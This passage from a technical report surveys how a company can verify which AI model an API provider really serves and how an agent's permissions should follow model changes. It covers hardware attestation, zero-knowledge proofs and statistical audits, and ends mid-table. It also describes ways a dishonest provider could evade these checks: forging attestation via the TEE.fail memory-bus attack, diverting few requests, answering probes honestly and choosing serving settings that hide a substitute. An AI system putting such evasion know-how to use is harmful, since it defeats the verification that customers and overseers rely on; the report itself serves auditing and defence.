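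*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on checking hosted models, notes that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A provider that serves a model on several kinds of chip might be able to attest only some of its answers.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation replaces some of the trust in a machine's operator with trust in the chip maker. The verifier relies on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and on the processor not leaking secrets.

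In the TEE.fail attack, published in 2026, researchers attached a device to the connection between the processor and its memory and extracted the keys that current TEEs use to sign attestation reports. According to Imamura, the equipment costs less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can forge a report containing any weight digest, and the verifier would have no reason to reject it.

The attack requires physical access to a machine, so it is of little use to a remote thief, but the machine's owner has that access. A provider that wanted to save money by secretly serving a cheaper model would have a motive and an opportunity to forge reports. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party host machines that produce important attestations, and suggests large cloud companies because they tightly control access to their data centres.

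If a company rents a confidential virtual machine from a cloud provider that has no interest in which model the company runs, a forged attestation report seems unlikely. If a model provider attests to the weights on its own machines, the report is still useful against outside hackers and careless engineers, but it is much weaker evidence that the provider is honest.

Formal proofs do not remove this problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated tool to verify that an attacker could not forge their system's evidence, but they assumed the hardware keys stayed secret. They also excluded physical attacks, including swapping the GPU, and side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing.

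A chip maker can respond to some flaws by updating the firmware and revoking trust in the old version. Verifiers that check for revocations will then reject reports from machines that have not installed the update. The company may need to renew its reference values at the same time, or its own machines could fail the check.

### Three drafts for reporting which model is running

A verifier and a finance system need a common format for information about the model. Three drafts from early 2026 propose different parts of one:

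| | EAT profile | Prove-Transform-Verify | Model lifecycle attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Messous and colleagues | Damodaran | Sharif |
| What it defines | Claims for an attestation token | Messages for requesting and checking attestation | A chain of signed records from training to each answer |
| How it identifies the model | ID, hash of the weights and architecture, separate hash of the computational graph | No dedicated field. A hash can go inside the evidence or proof | ID, version and weight hash |
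| Other information | Training dataset and region, privacy setting used in training, input policy, data retention, owner, capabilities, permitted APIs, list of software components | Nonce, attester, location and compliance rules, risk level, policy, result, time | Training-data digest, quantisation method and errors, deployment, signing key, hashes of the prompt and answer |
| Does it tie a single answer to the model? | No | Not in a defined field | Yes |
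| Expiry date of this version | 27 August 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 2 October 2026 |

All three are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, and none has the IETF's endorsement. In its standard notice, the IETF tells readers to cite such drafts only as "work in progress". Damodaran and Sharif list "Standards Track" as the intended status of their drafts, but this is only what they hope for. An earlier proposal, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025), expired in December 2025.

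The EAT profile fits the invoice agent's access token best, because its claims can go in an ordinary JWT. It also gives each model its own entry when an agent uses several. If one entry fails verification, Messous and colleagues require the verifier to reject the whole attestation unless the company's policy allows an exception. The company could allow an exception for a model that only formats reports and refuse one for the model that reads bank details.

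Damodaran wants agents to prove that they are running an authorised model, but the proposed proof shows only that a hash of the agent's configuration matches a value enrolled earlier. This may explain why the prototype needs only about 187 milliseconds to create a proof. According to the draft, the protocol does not detect weights that are replaced or fine-tuned after enrolment, so a company worried about model changes would need another safeguard.

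Sharif's draft comes closest to solving the problem of the harness and the inference server. Each answer carries a signature over the answer, the prompt and the weight hash. A separate record ties the signing key to the deployed weights and can include a hardware report. But the draft does not require the key to stay inside the machine that produced the report, so a provider that keeps the key elsewhere can sign answers from any model. *FlashProve-Next* describes such a signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

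### Why a digest is less useful for a closed model

If the invoice agent uses a closed model from an outside provider, the company has no weight file to hash, so the provider has to supply the reference value. A hardware report could then confirm, in Imamura's words, that "something with this digest is running". The company would still not know which model that was or how well it reads invoices.

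The EAT profile has the same limitation. For a model behind a cloud API, Messous and colleagues recommend including a model ID that the verifier can compare with the provider's endorsement. This gives the finance system a name in a standard format, but the company still has to trust the provider to use the name correctly.

An outside evaluator could test the weights and sign a statement containing their digest, the tests and the results. If the provider's servers later attested to the same digest, the company could rely on those results without seeing the weights. The evaluator would need access to the model, and the company would have to trust the evaluator's work.

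Imamura proposes an automated alternative called an attestable audit:

1. The provider loads its secret weights into a confidential machine with a public testing program.
2. The program hashes the weights and runs a benchmark, such as one for resistance to prompt injection.
3. The machine signs a report that contains the digest, the test settings and the score.
4. The company checks that the report came from the public testing program and compares the digest with the one from the provider's live servers.

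The company learns the score but not the weights. A provider could run many audits and publish only the best results, so Imamura advises customers to specify which tests they require. The idea is at an early stage. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on Python programs and has not been used to test a language model.

If the provider attests to its live servers, the company can also do some of this work itself by sending its 200 old bills to one of them and recording the digest from the hardware report. It can then tell if the digest later changes, even without knowing the model's name. If the provider uses several quantised copies of the model, the company will see several digests and should test each one.

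All of these methods rely on the inference server to compute the digest correctly. The server could instead load one model and report the digest of another. With a closed model, the server's code may be secret too, so to rule this out the provider would have to publish the code or let somebody the company trusts inspect it.

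## Checking a remote model through its outputs or a proof of computation

Hardware attestation requires the provider's cooperation, which customers of model APIs can rarely get. The company that owns the invoice agent usually receives only text and a model name. It can compare that text with text from a model it knows, which gives statistical evidence about the endpoint (the address that answers its calls). If the provider does extra work, the company can also get evidence about a single reply.

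### The two-sample test

Because even an honest endpoint can answer the same bill differently each time, comparing one reply with another reveals little. A two-sample test compares two collections of replies and checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed such a test for model APIs. The company could use it as follows:

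1. It chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 old bills.
2. It collects ten replies to each bill from a reference. For an open-weight model, the reference can be the published weights on a machine the company trusts. For a closed model, it can only be the same API at an earlier date.
3. It collects ten replies to each bill from the endpoint, with the same settings.
4. It calculates a distance between the two collections.
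5. It shuffles all the replies into two random groups, calculates the distance again, and repeats this many times.
6. If fewer than 5% of the random groupings give a distance as large as the real one, it concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one prompt it is:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

P is the reference's probability distribution over replies, and Q is the endpoint's. The replies y and y′ are independent samples from P, and z and z′ are independent samples from Q. E means the average over all such pairs. The kernel k scores how similar two replies are. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them, so it gives zero if the two distributions are the same. Gao and colleagues then average the result over the prompts.

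Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose that a bill has a smudged total and each reply is a single token. The reference reads "420" 90% of the time and "240" 10% of the time, while the endpoint's shares are 60% and 40%:

E[k(y, y′)] = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

E[k(z, z′)] = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

E[k(y, z)] = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

MMD = 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18

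The company has only samples, so its estimate will rarely be exactly zero even for identical models. The shuffling in step 5 shows how large the estimate can get by chance.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It almost always detected a swap between unrelated models, but its power was only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

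Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11. A flag meant only that the replies differed from those of Meta's published weights, which quantisation or a mistake in the host's software could have caused, as well as fraud. Some hosts' replies, though, differed more from those of Meta's weights than a completely different model's would have. The results for these endpoints have little bearing on today's services.

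### Audits of commercial APIs since 2025

A dishonest provider can make the test much less effective. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several ways to do so. The provider can quantise the advertised model instead of replacing it, or randomly mix that model's replies with those of a cheaper one. It can also recognise benchmark questions and use the advertised model to answer them, or return less information with each reply.

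Honest hosts also change a model's outputs, because they choose their own temperature, penalise repeated words and add system prompts, usually without documenting any of it. A test that flags every difference would wrongly flag many of these hosts, but one that allows for all these differences may miss a real substitution.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how serious this problem is. The researchers adjusted two older tests, one of them the MMD test, to accept 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of a model. They then simulated a provider that diverted 10% of 200 requests to a cheaper model. Both tests had zero power to detect the diversion.

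Their own method requires the auditor to run the advertised model, so it works only for open weights. The auditor feeds each reply to the model and calculates how surprising the text is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it. Hₜ is the average surprise at that position for tokens sampled from the model, and σₜ² is the variance. Suppose that at each of ten positions the model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%. It would pick the less likely token about once. A reply that has the less likely token at four of the positions has a z of about 3.2.

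An honest host's settings shift the scores of all its replies together, whereas a substitute model gives some individual replies unusually high scores. The method therefore first finds the temperature at which the batch's scores centre on zero. It then counts the replies whose z is still above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than the legitimate configurations would produce.

The researchers collected 143,955 replies from 26 ordinary endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and from endpoints that served six possible substitutes. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of the 26 ordinary endpoints. When 10% of requests were diverted to a substitute, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

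The results for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests and each host's default settings show how much depends on the substitute:

| Substitute model | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same older release, which the test usually detected at one host but almost never on its developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests did not help. The way a host serves a substitute can evidently hide it, so a dishonest provider might be able to search for settings that do this. The researchers mixed the real and substitute replies themselves, so the study does not show how often commercial hosts divert requests.

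Some audits still have trouble telling honest changes from dishonest ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests an audit for gateways, services that pass a customer's requests on to models from several providers. With 80 samples, the audit flagged a different model 78% of the time and a slightly different temperature only 8% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works before it answers, had changed. A company that relied on the flag alone could easily accuse an honest gateway. The audit's estimate of the share of diverted requests was a better guide, at 53% for the different model and 14% for the changed effort.

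*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) provides some evidence that sellers make false claims about which model they serve. It examines shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. It identifies 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and audits three in detail, finding widespread differences from the official APIs. At some endpoints, fingerprints (characteristic patterns in a model's replies) also suggested that another model was answering. An auditor can compare these patterns with those of known models, so fingerprinting, unlike the MMD test, may indicate which model has replaced the advertised one. Three services are too few to estimate how common such substitution is, and a company that buys directly from the developer avoids this kind of reseller.

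Fingerprints are weaker against a provider that tries to evade them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) argues that methods that rely only on behaviour or style often perform poorly under realistic substitution. It instead examines the reasoning summaries that some hosted services show users. These summaries give the auditor more to compare, but they also come from the provider.

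### Tracking log probabilities

If an API returns the probabilities of candidate tokens, the company can monitor it more cheaply. The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* requests one token per call. It averages the logarithm of each token's probability over repeated calls to smooth out random variation, then checks whether the averages have changed. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

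The company could run such a check every hour. It would detect many changes that don't affect how well the model reads bills, so an alert is a better reason to rerun the 200 old bills than to stop payments. The method also depends on the provider reporting probabilities honestly, and a provider could stop reporting them.

### How many probes the company needs

Suppose that a provider diverts 10% of requests to a cheaper model, and that a probe exposes a diverted request half the time. The chance that any one probe exposes the diversion is:

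0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05

The chance that n probes all miss it is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one detection, the company needs:

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

It therefore needs 59 probes. The number rises quickly as the provider diverts fewer requests:

| Share of requests diverted | Probes for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 25% | 23 |
| 10% | 59 |
| 1% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 5,990 |

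The calculation holds only if the provider decides independently for each request whether to divert it. If it instead diverted every request from one customer in ten, the other nine could send any number of probes without detecting the diversion. The calculation also depends on the provider treating probes like ordinary requests, so the company should disguise them as real bills and send them from the same account as the agent.

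The most unrealistic assumption is that there are no false alarms. If a probe wrongly accuses an honest endpoint just 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation in 59 probes is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 0.45

Practical audits count suspicious replies and set a threshold instead of acting on the first one. This either takes more requests or lowers the chance of detection.

Even a reliable audit only describes the endpoint over a period. If the finance system paid the wrong supplier yesterday, the audit cannot show which model chose that payment.

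### Activation commitments

The provider can save evidence while it computes a reply. As a model processes text, its layers pass numbers called activations to one another. Different weights produce different activations, so the activations identify the model much better than the reply's text does. *TOPLOC* (2025) turns the activations into a compact record, which the provider sends with the reply.

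The verifier needs the model's weights. It runs the prompt and the reply through the model and checks that its own activations match the record, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. This is faster than producing the reply, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together rather than one at a time. The records take up less than a thousandth of the space of the raw activations. In the developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

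Matching activations show that somebody ran the advertised model on this text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the reply, then run the advertised model over the finished text once to produce a valid record. This would save less money than skipping the advertised model entirely, but it would still save some, because generating text is usually slower than processing finished text. To prevent this, the verifier must also check that the advertised model would plausibly have chosen those tokens. *DiFR* (2025) treats this check, sampling verification, as a separate category of method.

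*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the verifier does not need the whole model. The provider commits to the weights and every intermediate value with a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets the provider later reveal one entry and prove that the entry has not changed. The verifier picks a few random paths through the network, and the provider reveals the values and weights along them.

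In a test with Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, checking took about 12 milliseconds and the proof was about 3.4 MB. An older cryptographic system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to create a proof for the same model. The faster method gives less certainty, because the verifier samples only part of the computation and a provider could cheat on the rest. A single cheat may go undetected, but a provider that cheats hundreds of times is much more likely to be caught. The method suits open models better than closed ones, since every proof reveals some of the weights.

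### Running the computation again

A second party with the same weights can also repeat the whole computation. The provider sends the prompt, the reply, the settings and the random seed (the number that determines the random choices). The second party runs the model and compares the results. This takes about as much computation as the original run, and it works for a model of any size that the second party can run.

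In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) points out that the method requires a repeatable computation and an honest party that holds the weights. Ordinary serving software doesn't give identical results on every run, so a provider would have to use software that does. For a closed model, the honest party would have to be an auditor entrusted with the provider's weights.

If the two parties disagree, a referee can settle the dispute by running a single step of the computation. Both parties record the state of the computation after each step. The referee asks them to compare their records at the halfway point. If the records match, the disagreement lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until one step remains, then runs that step to see who is right. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

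### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it or learning the secret data it used. For a closed model, the secret data would be the weights. The provider could prove a reply to the invoice agent as follows:

1. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every run.
2. It publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them.
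3. It runs the model on the bill and keeps the intermediate values.
4. It writes the computation as equations between those values. One equation might state that a layer's output equals its input multiplied by its weights.
5. It commits to the values. A hash function then picks random points at which the provider must show that the equations hold.
6. The company checks the proof against the prompt, the reply and the published commitment.

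A few random points are enough because the prover turns the equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the hash function picks one of N possible points, a false equation passes with a probability of at most d/N. With d = 3 and N = 2¹²⁴, roughly the size Solberg uses for such checks, this is:

3 / 2¹²⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for the commitments. That estimate comes from multiplying the time for one pass through the model by 2,000, but a prover can cover a finished reply in a single pass.

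Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, have made the proofs much more practical. Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and describes it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, built Sable. The figures for FlashProve below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

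| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B: about 32 billion parameters, all active |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 requests | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 a second |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
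| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Extra computation | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving | 41 to 50 times the time of Sable's own serving software |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No |

The two overheads are not directly comparable because their baselines use different software. But both are now below 100x, and Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. A FlashProve commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.

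FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens may be too small for the invoice agent's instructions, tool list and a long bill. Sable is unsuitable if the agent uses a closed model, because a customer could reconstruct all the weights after about 19,000 proofs.

The proofs also differ in what they cover. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default proves only one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. This mode does not check random sampling, and it still passes a reply that the provider has cut short. Sable proves every token, including the random choices and where the reply ends. The difference is important for a payment, since a correct first digit does not guarantee a correct account number. Solberg has an interest in the comparison but also lists several ways in which FlashProve is ahead, including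 smaller proofs and a larger model.

Each system proves only that a whole-number version of the model produced the reply, and that version sometimes behaves differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. The effect on useful work may be small, because Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But the company would still have to run its 200 old bills on the whole-number version, and the provider would have to serve that version.

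*FlashProve-Next* tries to avoid this conversion by proving replies from ordinary serving software, with random sampling and without revealing hidden prompts. It is at a much earlier stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the argument that its fastest version keeps the weights secret is incomplete.

FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol. According to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match exactly, so someone still has to compare them. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system yet.

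Proving everything would be cumbersome. If the invoice agent made 20 calls of 1,024 tokens to process one bill, the proofs would take up about 376 MB, and checking them one after another on 24 threads would take nearly six minutes. The company could instead ask for proofs of a random selection of past replies. A full proof would expose every diverted request, not just half of them, so if the provider diverted 10% of requests, the company would need:

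n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.90 ≈ 28.4

That is 29 proofs instead of 59 probes, with almost no risk of a false alarm. The provider also could not treat those requests differently, because it would not know which ones the company would choose. It could still refuse to supply a proof or blame a technical fault, so the contract should count a missing proof as a failed check.

### Binding Agent ID

All of these methods are about the model. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose a system called BAID that links a person, an agent's program and a particular run of that program. For the invoice agent, BAID would work like this:

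1. The owner stores a biometric template, such as a record of their face, in the agent's configuration. The agent checks its operator against the template before it will work.
2. The owner proves their legal identity and registers the agent on a blockchain, a shared public record that nobody can quietly alter. The agent's identifier is a commitment to its program.
3. When the agent contacts the finance system, it sends a proof that the program now running matches the identifier. It also sends a signed credential that contains the owner's permission.

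The proof in step 3 comes from a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which runs an ordinary program and proves that it followed the program's instructions. Lin and colleagues report that verification, which the finance system would perform, takes milliseconds. Creating the proof usually takes much longer.

BAID's commitment covers the program and its configuration, but it would cover the weights only if they were part of that program. The invoice agent's model is hosted elsewhere, so its reply enters the program as external input. The proof could show that the harness handled the reply correctly even if the provider had replaced the model that morning. If the company put the weights inside the program, the zkVM would have to prove the whole model calculation too. Proving it that way would probably be much slower than using FlashProve, which is designed only for this kind of computation.

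The two kinds of proof could complement each other. The harness's committed program could refuse any reply without a valid proof from the model provider. The finance system would then have evidence about both the model's weights and the code that turned the reply into a payment. The biometric check suits the invoice agent less well, because the agent processes the mailbox at night when no operator is present.

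### The methods compared

| Method | What the evidence covers | Access the company needs | Cost | Can a dishonest provider evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Endpoint | Replies from the API and from a reference | Under $1 per audit in 2024 | Yes, by answering probes honestly or diverting few requests |
| Outlier count, as in *API-TAIL* | Endpoint | Replies, and the weights of the advertised model | Under $0.16 and 2–8 GPU minutes for 200 requests | Yes, in the same ways, or with a similar substitute |
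| Log-probability tracking | Endpoint | An API that returns log probabilities | One output token per call | Yes, by withholding or falsifying the probabilities |
| Activation commitment | One request | The weights and the provider's record | Less than generating the reply again | Possibly, by running the advertised model over another model's text |
| Randomly sampled computation | One request | A commitment to the weights | Milliseconds and about 3.4 MB | Sometimes on one request, rarely over many |
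| Re-execution | One request | The weights, settings and random seed, or an auditor who has them | About one more run | No, if the computation is repeatable and the second party is honest |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One request | A commitment to the weights | About 40 to 95 times ordinary inference | Not for the tokens it proves, but the provider can refuse to supply it |
| BAID | One run of the agent's program | The agent's registered identifier | Milliseconds to check, more to create | Yes, if the model runs outside the committed program |

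## What happens to an agent's permissions when its model changes

Suppose the invoice agent has used one model version for six months, and the company wants to move it from this version 1 to the newer version 2. The prompt, tools and harness stay the same. The company has to decide whether the agent keeps its permission to file payments, and it can build that decision into its identity system in four ways:

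- give the agent a new identity for every model version
- keep one identity and put the version in each token as a signed attribute
- keep one identity and check the version only when the agent gets or renews a credential
- keep one identity and record the version only in the log

### A new identity for every version

Under this design, version 2 starts as a new agent with no permissions. An administrator registers it, grants it a role in the finance system after testing, and disables the old entry. The log shows which version made each payment, but an auditor needs a record linking the two names to follow the agent's history. The administrator can roll back by re-enabling the old entry if the model is still available. But if the provider withdraws version 1 overnight because of a safety problem, the agent can't make payments until somebody approves a replacement. The company can prepare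 by testing a second model and keeping its entry ready.

The main argument for this design is that an untested model can't inherit trust by accident. One way to enforce the design is to put a hash of the model in the agent's identity. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) bases an agent's identity on a decentralised identifier (DID), a permanent identifier that its owner controls with a private key. The DID points to a document containing the agent's public keys and other details, which can include a hash of the model's parameters and software version.

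Otsuka and colleagues interpret this to mean that any change to the model invalidates the identity. But the proposal itself lets the owner update the document without changing the identifier. A model change would invalidate the identity only if the identifier contained the hash or every service rejected credentials issued for the old hash. Both rules require a hash that the invoice agent's owner can't compute.

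*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a strict check of this kind. Before the model runs, a monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses the request if any differ. The checks are simple comparisons inside one program, so the simulation shows how the rule works but not whether a company could get reliable evidence from a model provider. The monitor checks only when a request first arrives, so it could miss a change of model later in the task.

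New identities also create administrative work. If 12 offices each have an invoice agent with access to five services, and the company changes the model four times a year, administrators have to make:

12 × 5 × 4 = 240 grants a year

Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection for large fleets in *ICAN-Deploy*. A million self-driving vehicles, each updated weekly, would need a million new identities a week, and every system that relies on those identities would have to be notified of each change. A company with a single invoice agent would have little extra work.

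### One identity with the version as a signed attribute

Here the agent keeps its identifier, and each token also contains a signed claim with the model version. The finance system could then apply a policy like this:

```
invoice-agent, version 1:          payments up to €500
invoice-agent, version 2:          payments up to €50
invoice-agent, any other version:  no payments
```

The administrator approves an upgrade by adding a line, and rolls back by removing it and pointing the harness at version 1 again. In an emergency, the company can approve a replacement with a low limit, so the agent keeps paying small bills while staff test the replacement. The log has one continuous history with the version next to each payment. The drawback is that every service has to support the claim, because a service that ignores it will treat all versions alike.

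The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues makes a good case for keeping an agent's identifier stable when its model is upgraded, so that existing permissions and delegations still work. The draft also allows credentials to carry further attributes, which could include a signed model version.

ICAN-Deploy applies a similar idea to robots. Its identity hash covers the robot's prompt, policies, persona, software runtime and the names of its capabilities, such as "grasp", but not the capabilities' versions. Qin and colleagues upgraded a simulated robot arm 100 times, and the hash never changed. When they added the version numbers to the hash, every upgrade produced three identities: one before the trial of the new version, one during it and one after it. This outcome follows directly from the choice of what to hash, but it illustrates how changing identities complicate an audit, because an auditor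 would have to work out which identity each log entry belonged to.

Qin and colleagues also conclude that a robot certified once can receive any later version of its capabilities under the same certificate. That is too permissive for a payment agent because, as they warn, "Identity invariance is not behavioural invariance." A new version of "grasp" could use much more force under the same identity. The inputs to the hash also don't identify the language model that plans the robot's actions. A stable identifier makes permissions easy to look up, but it doesn't show that they are still appropriate.

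### Checking the version at issuance and renewal

The identity provider can check the model version so that the finance system doesn't have to. If version 2 is not on the approved list, the agent's next request for a credential fails. This suits a company whose agent uses dozens of services, because none of them has to handle model versions. It also fits AIMS well, since the draft places its posture assessment at the points where a credential is issued or renewed.

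The finance system's log would show only the agent's name, so an auditor would have to match the time of a payment with the identity provider's record of its checks. A rollback or an emergency replacement takes one edit to the approved list. A newly approved version can get access at the next request, but a version whose approval is withdrawn keeps its access until its existing credentials expire.

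In *AgentDID*, Xu and Liu (2026) propose verifying an agent's state when it interacts with another party, including whether its context and capabilities are still valid. Checking the model at that point would greatly shorten the delay, but the company would need fresh evidence for every interaction.

### Recording the version only in the log

With this design, version 2 gets version 1's full authority as soon as it answers its first call. Upgrades and rollbacks never interrupt the agent's work, and the company can switch to a replacement model immediately. But the company can stop a dangerous version only by reconfiguring the harness or disabling the agent.

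The log is still useful because, if version 2 turns out to misread one supplier's bills, the company can find every payment that version contributed to and check those first. The harness could store each response's model name under the identifier that AIMS already requires for linking records of the same request.

### How long an old token stays usable

Suppose the agent's workload credential lasts 60 minutes and its access tokens last five, and that the finance system does not check for revoked tokens. If the identity provider checks the model just before noon and the model changes at noon, the credential works until almost 1 p.m. Just before it expires, the harness can use it to get one more access token. The longest delay is therefore:

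60 + 5 = 65 minutes

With access tokens that last a day, as in the examples in the Cross App Access draft, the delay would be 25 hours. AIMS sets no maximum lifetime.

| Design | The company withdraws approval of version 1 at noon | The provider moves the alias to version 2 at noon without notice |
|---|---|---|
| New identity | Up to 5 minutes after an administrator disables the old entry | Until somebody notices and disables the entry, plus 5 minutes |
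| Signed attribute | No delay, if the finance system updates its policy at noon | Until the authorisation server learns of the change, plus 5 minutes |
| Check at renewal | Up to 65 minutes | Up to 65 minutes if the check covers the model that is running. No limit if it only reads the alias |
| Log only | No limit | No limit |

As the last column shows, strict rules are not enough, because the harness will keep using version 1's identity with version 2's answers until someone supplies reliable information about the change.

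### Who can vouch for the version

Four parties could supply that information, and each might have a reason to get it wrong or keep it private:

| Party | What it can state | Possible reason to misstate or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights and settings behind each reply | To hide a cheaper substitute or a fault, or to protect trade secrets |
| Cloud host | Which weight file its machines loaded | To protect a client's secrets, or to hide its own cost-cutting if it also sells access to the model |
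| The company using the agent | Which model its harness requested, and which name came back | To avoid re-testing, or to shift blame after a bad payment |
| Outside evaluator | How a particular version performed in its tests | To keep a paying client, or to keep its access to new models |

Only the provider of a closed model is sure to know both its weights and its settings, so most companies will rely on what the provider tells them. They can reduce that reliance by combining statements from parties with different interests, such as an evaluator's signed test results and a separate cloud host's attestation of the same weights. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) includes the model version in the state that a security chip signs, although its experiment used a stand-in for the model's digest.

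An outsider can also check the provider's statement against the agent's behaviour. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) compares a coding agent's messages, actions and code changes with samples from known models. It treats a model alias as a claim that one of a documented set of models is answering. The check can therefore expose a model from outside the set, but it does not count a switch between permitted versions as a violation. The result is evidence about the claim but does not prove which weights the server has loaded.

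A contract can give the provider a reason to report model versions accurately. The company could ask for notice before any change, the correct version name in every response, and records that an auditor can inspect later. These terms matter more because the law offers little help. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents.

### What official bodies ask for

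NIST's February 2026 concept paper asks whether authorisation policies can change when an agent's context changes, for example when the agent gains new tools. None of its questions mentions a new model version. The paper also lists SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, as a candidate for managing agents. SCIM could automate much of the work of issuing a new identity for each model version.

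NIST followed the paper on 27 October with a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). It also plans a project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents, according to Galluzzo.

Otsuka and colleagues summarise two relevant documents from Singapore, and their summary includes no rule for a change of model. A framework from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers accountability, transparency, human oversight and data governance. An addendum from its Cyber Security Agency calls for a registry of trusted agents, verifiable credentials with short-lived tokens, and no delegation of privileges between agents without explicit authorisation. Otsuka and colleagues describe these as requirements, but their reference list shows that the addendum was a draft for public consultation.

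The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Such a modification is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses that the Act lists.

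An agent that only pays suppliers' bills is unlikely to count as high-risk. The company would still benefit from planning for changes by deciding before an upgrade what tests a new version must pass.

### What evidence would justify keeping the permissions

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's model changes and everything else stays the same. They gave three open-weight models the same role description, memories and rules, and tested each on 96 items covering 12 regulated fields. The agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose an action in a scenario and faced a challenge to its choice. With repetitions and variations, the experiment came to 5,760 runs.

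| Model | Strongly committed to following the rules | Followed them after the challenge |
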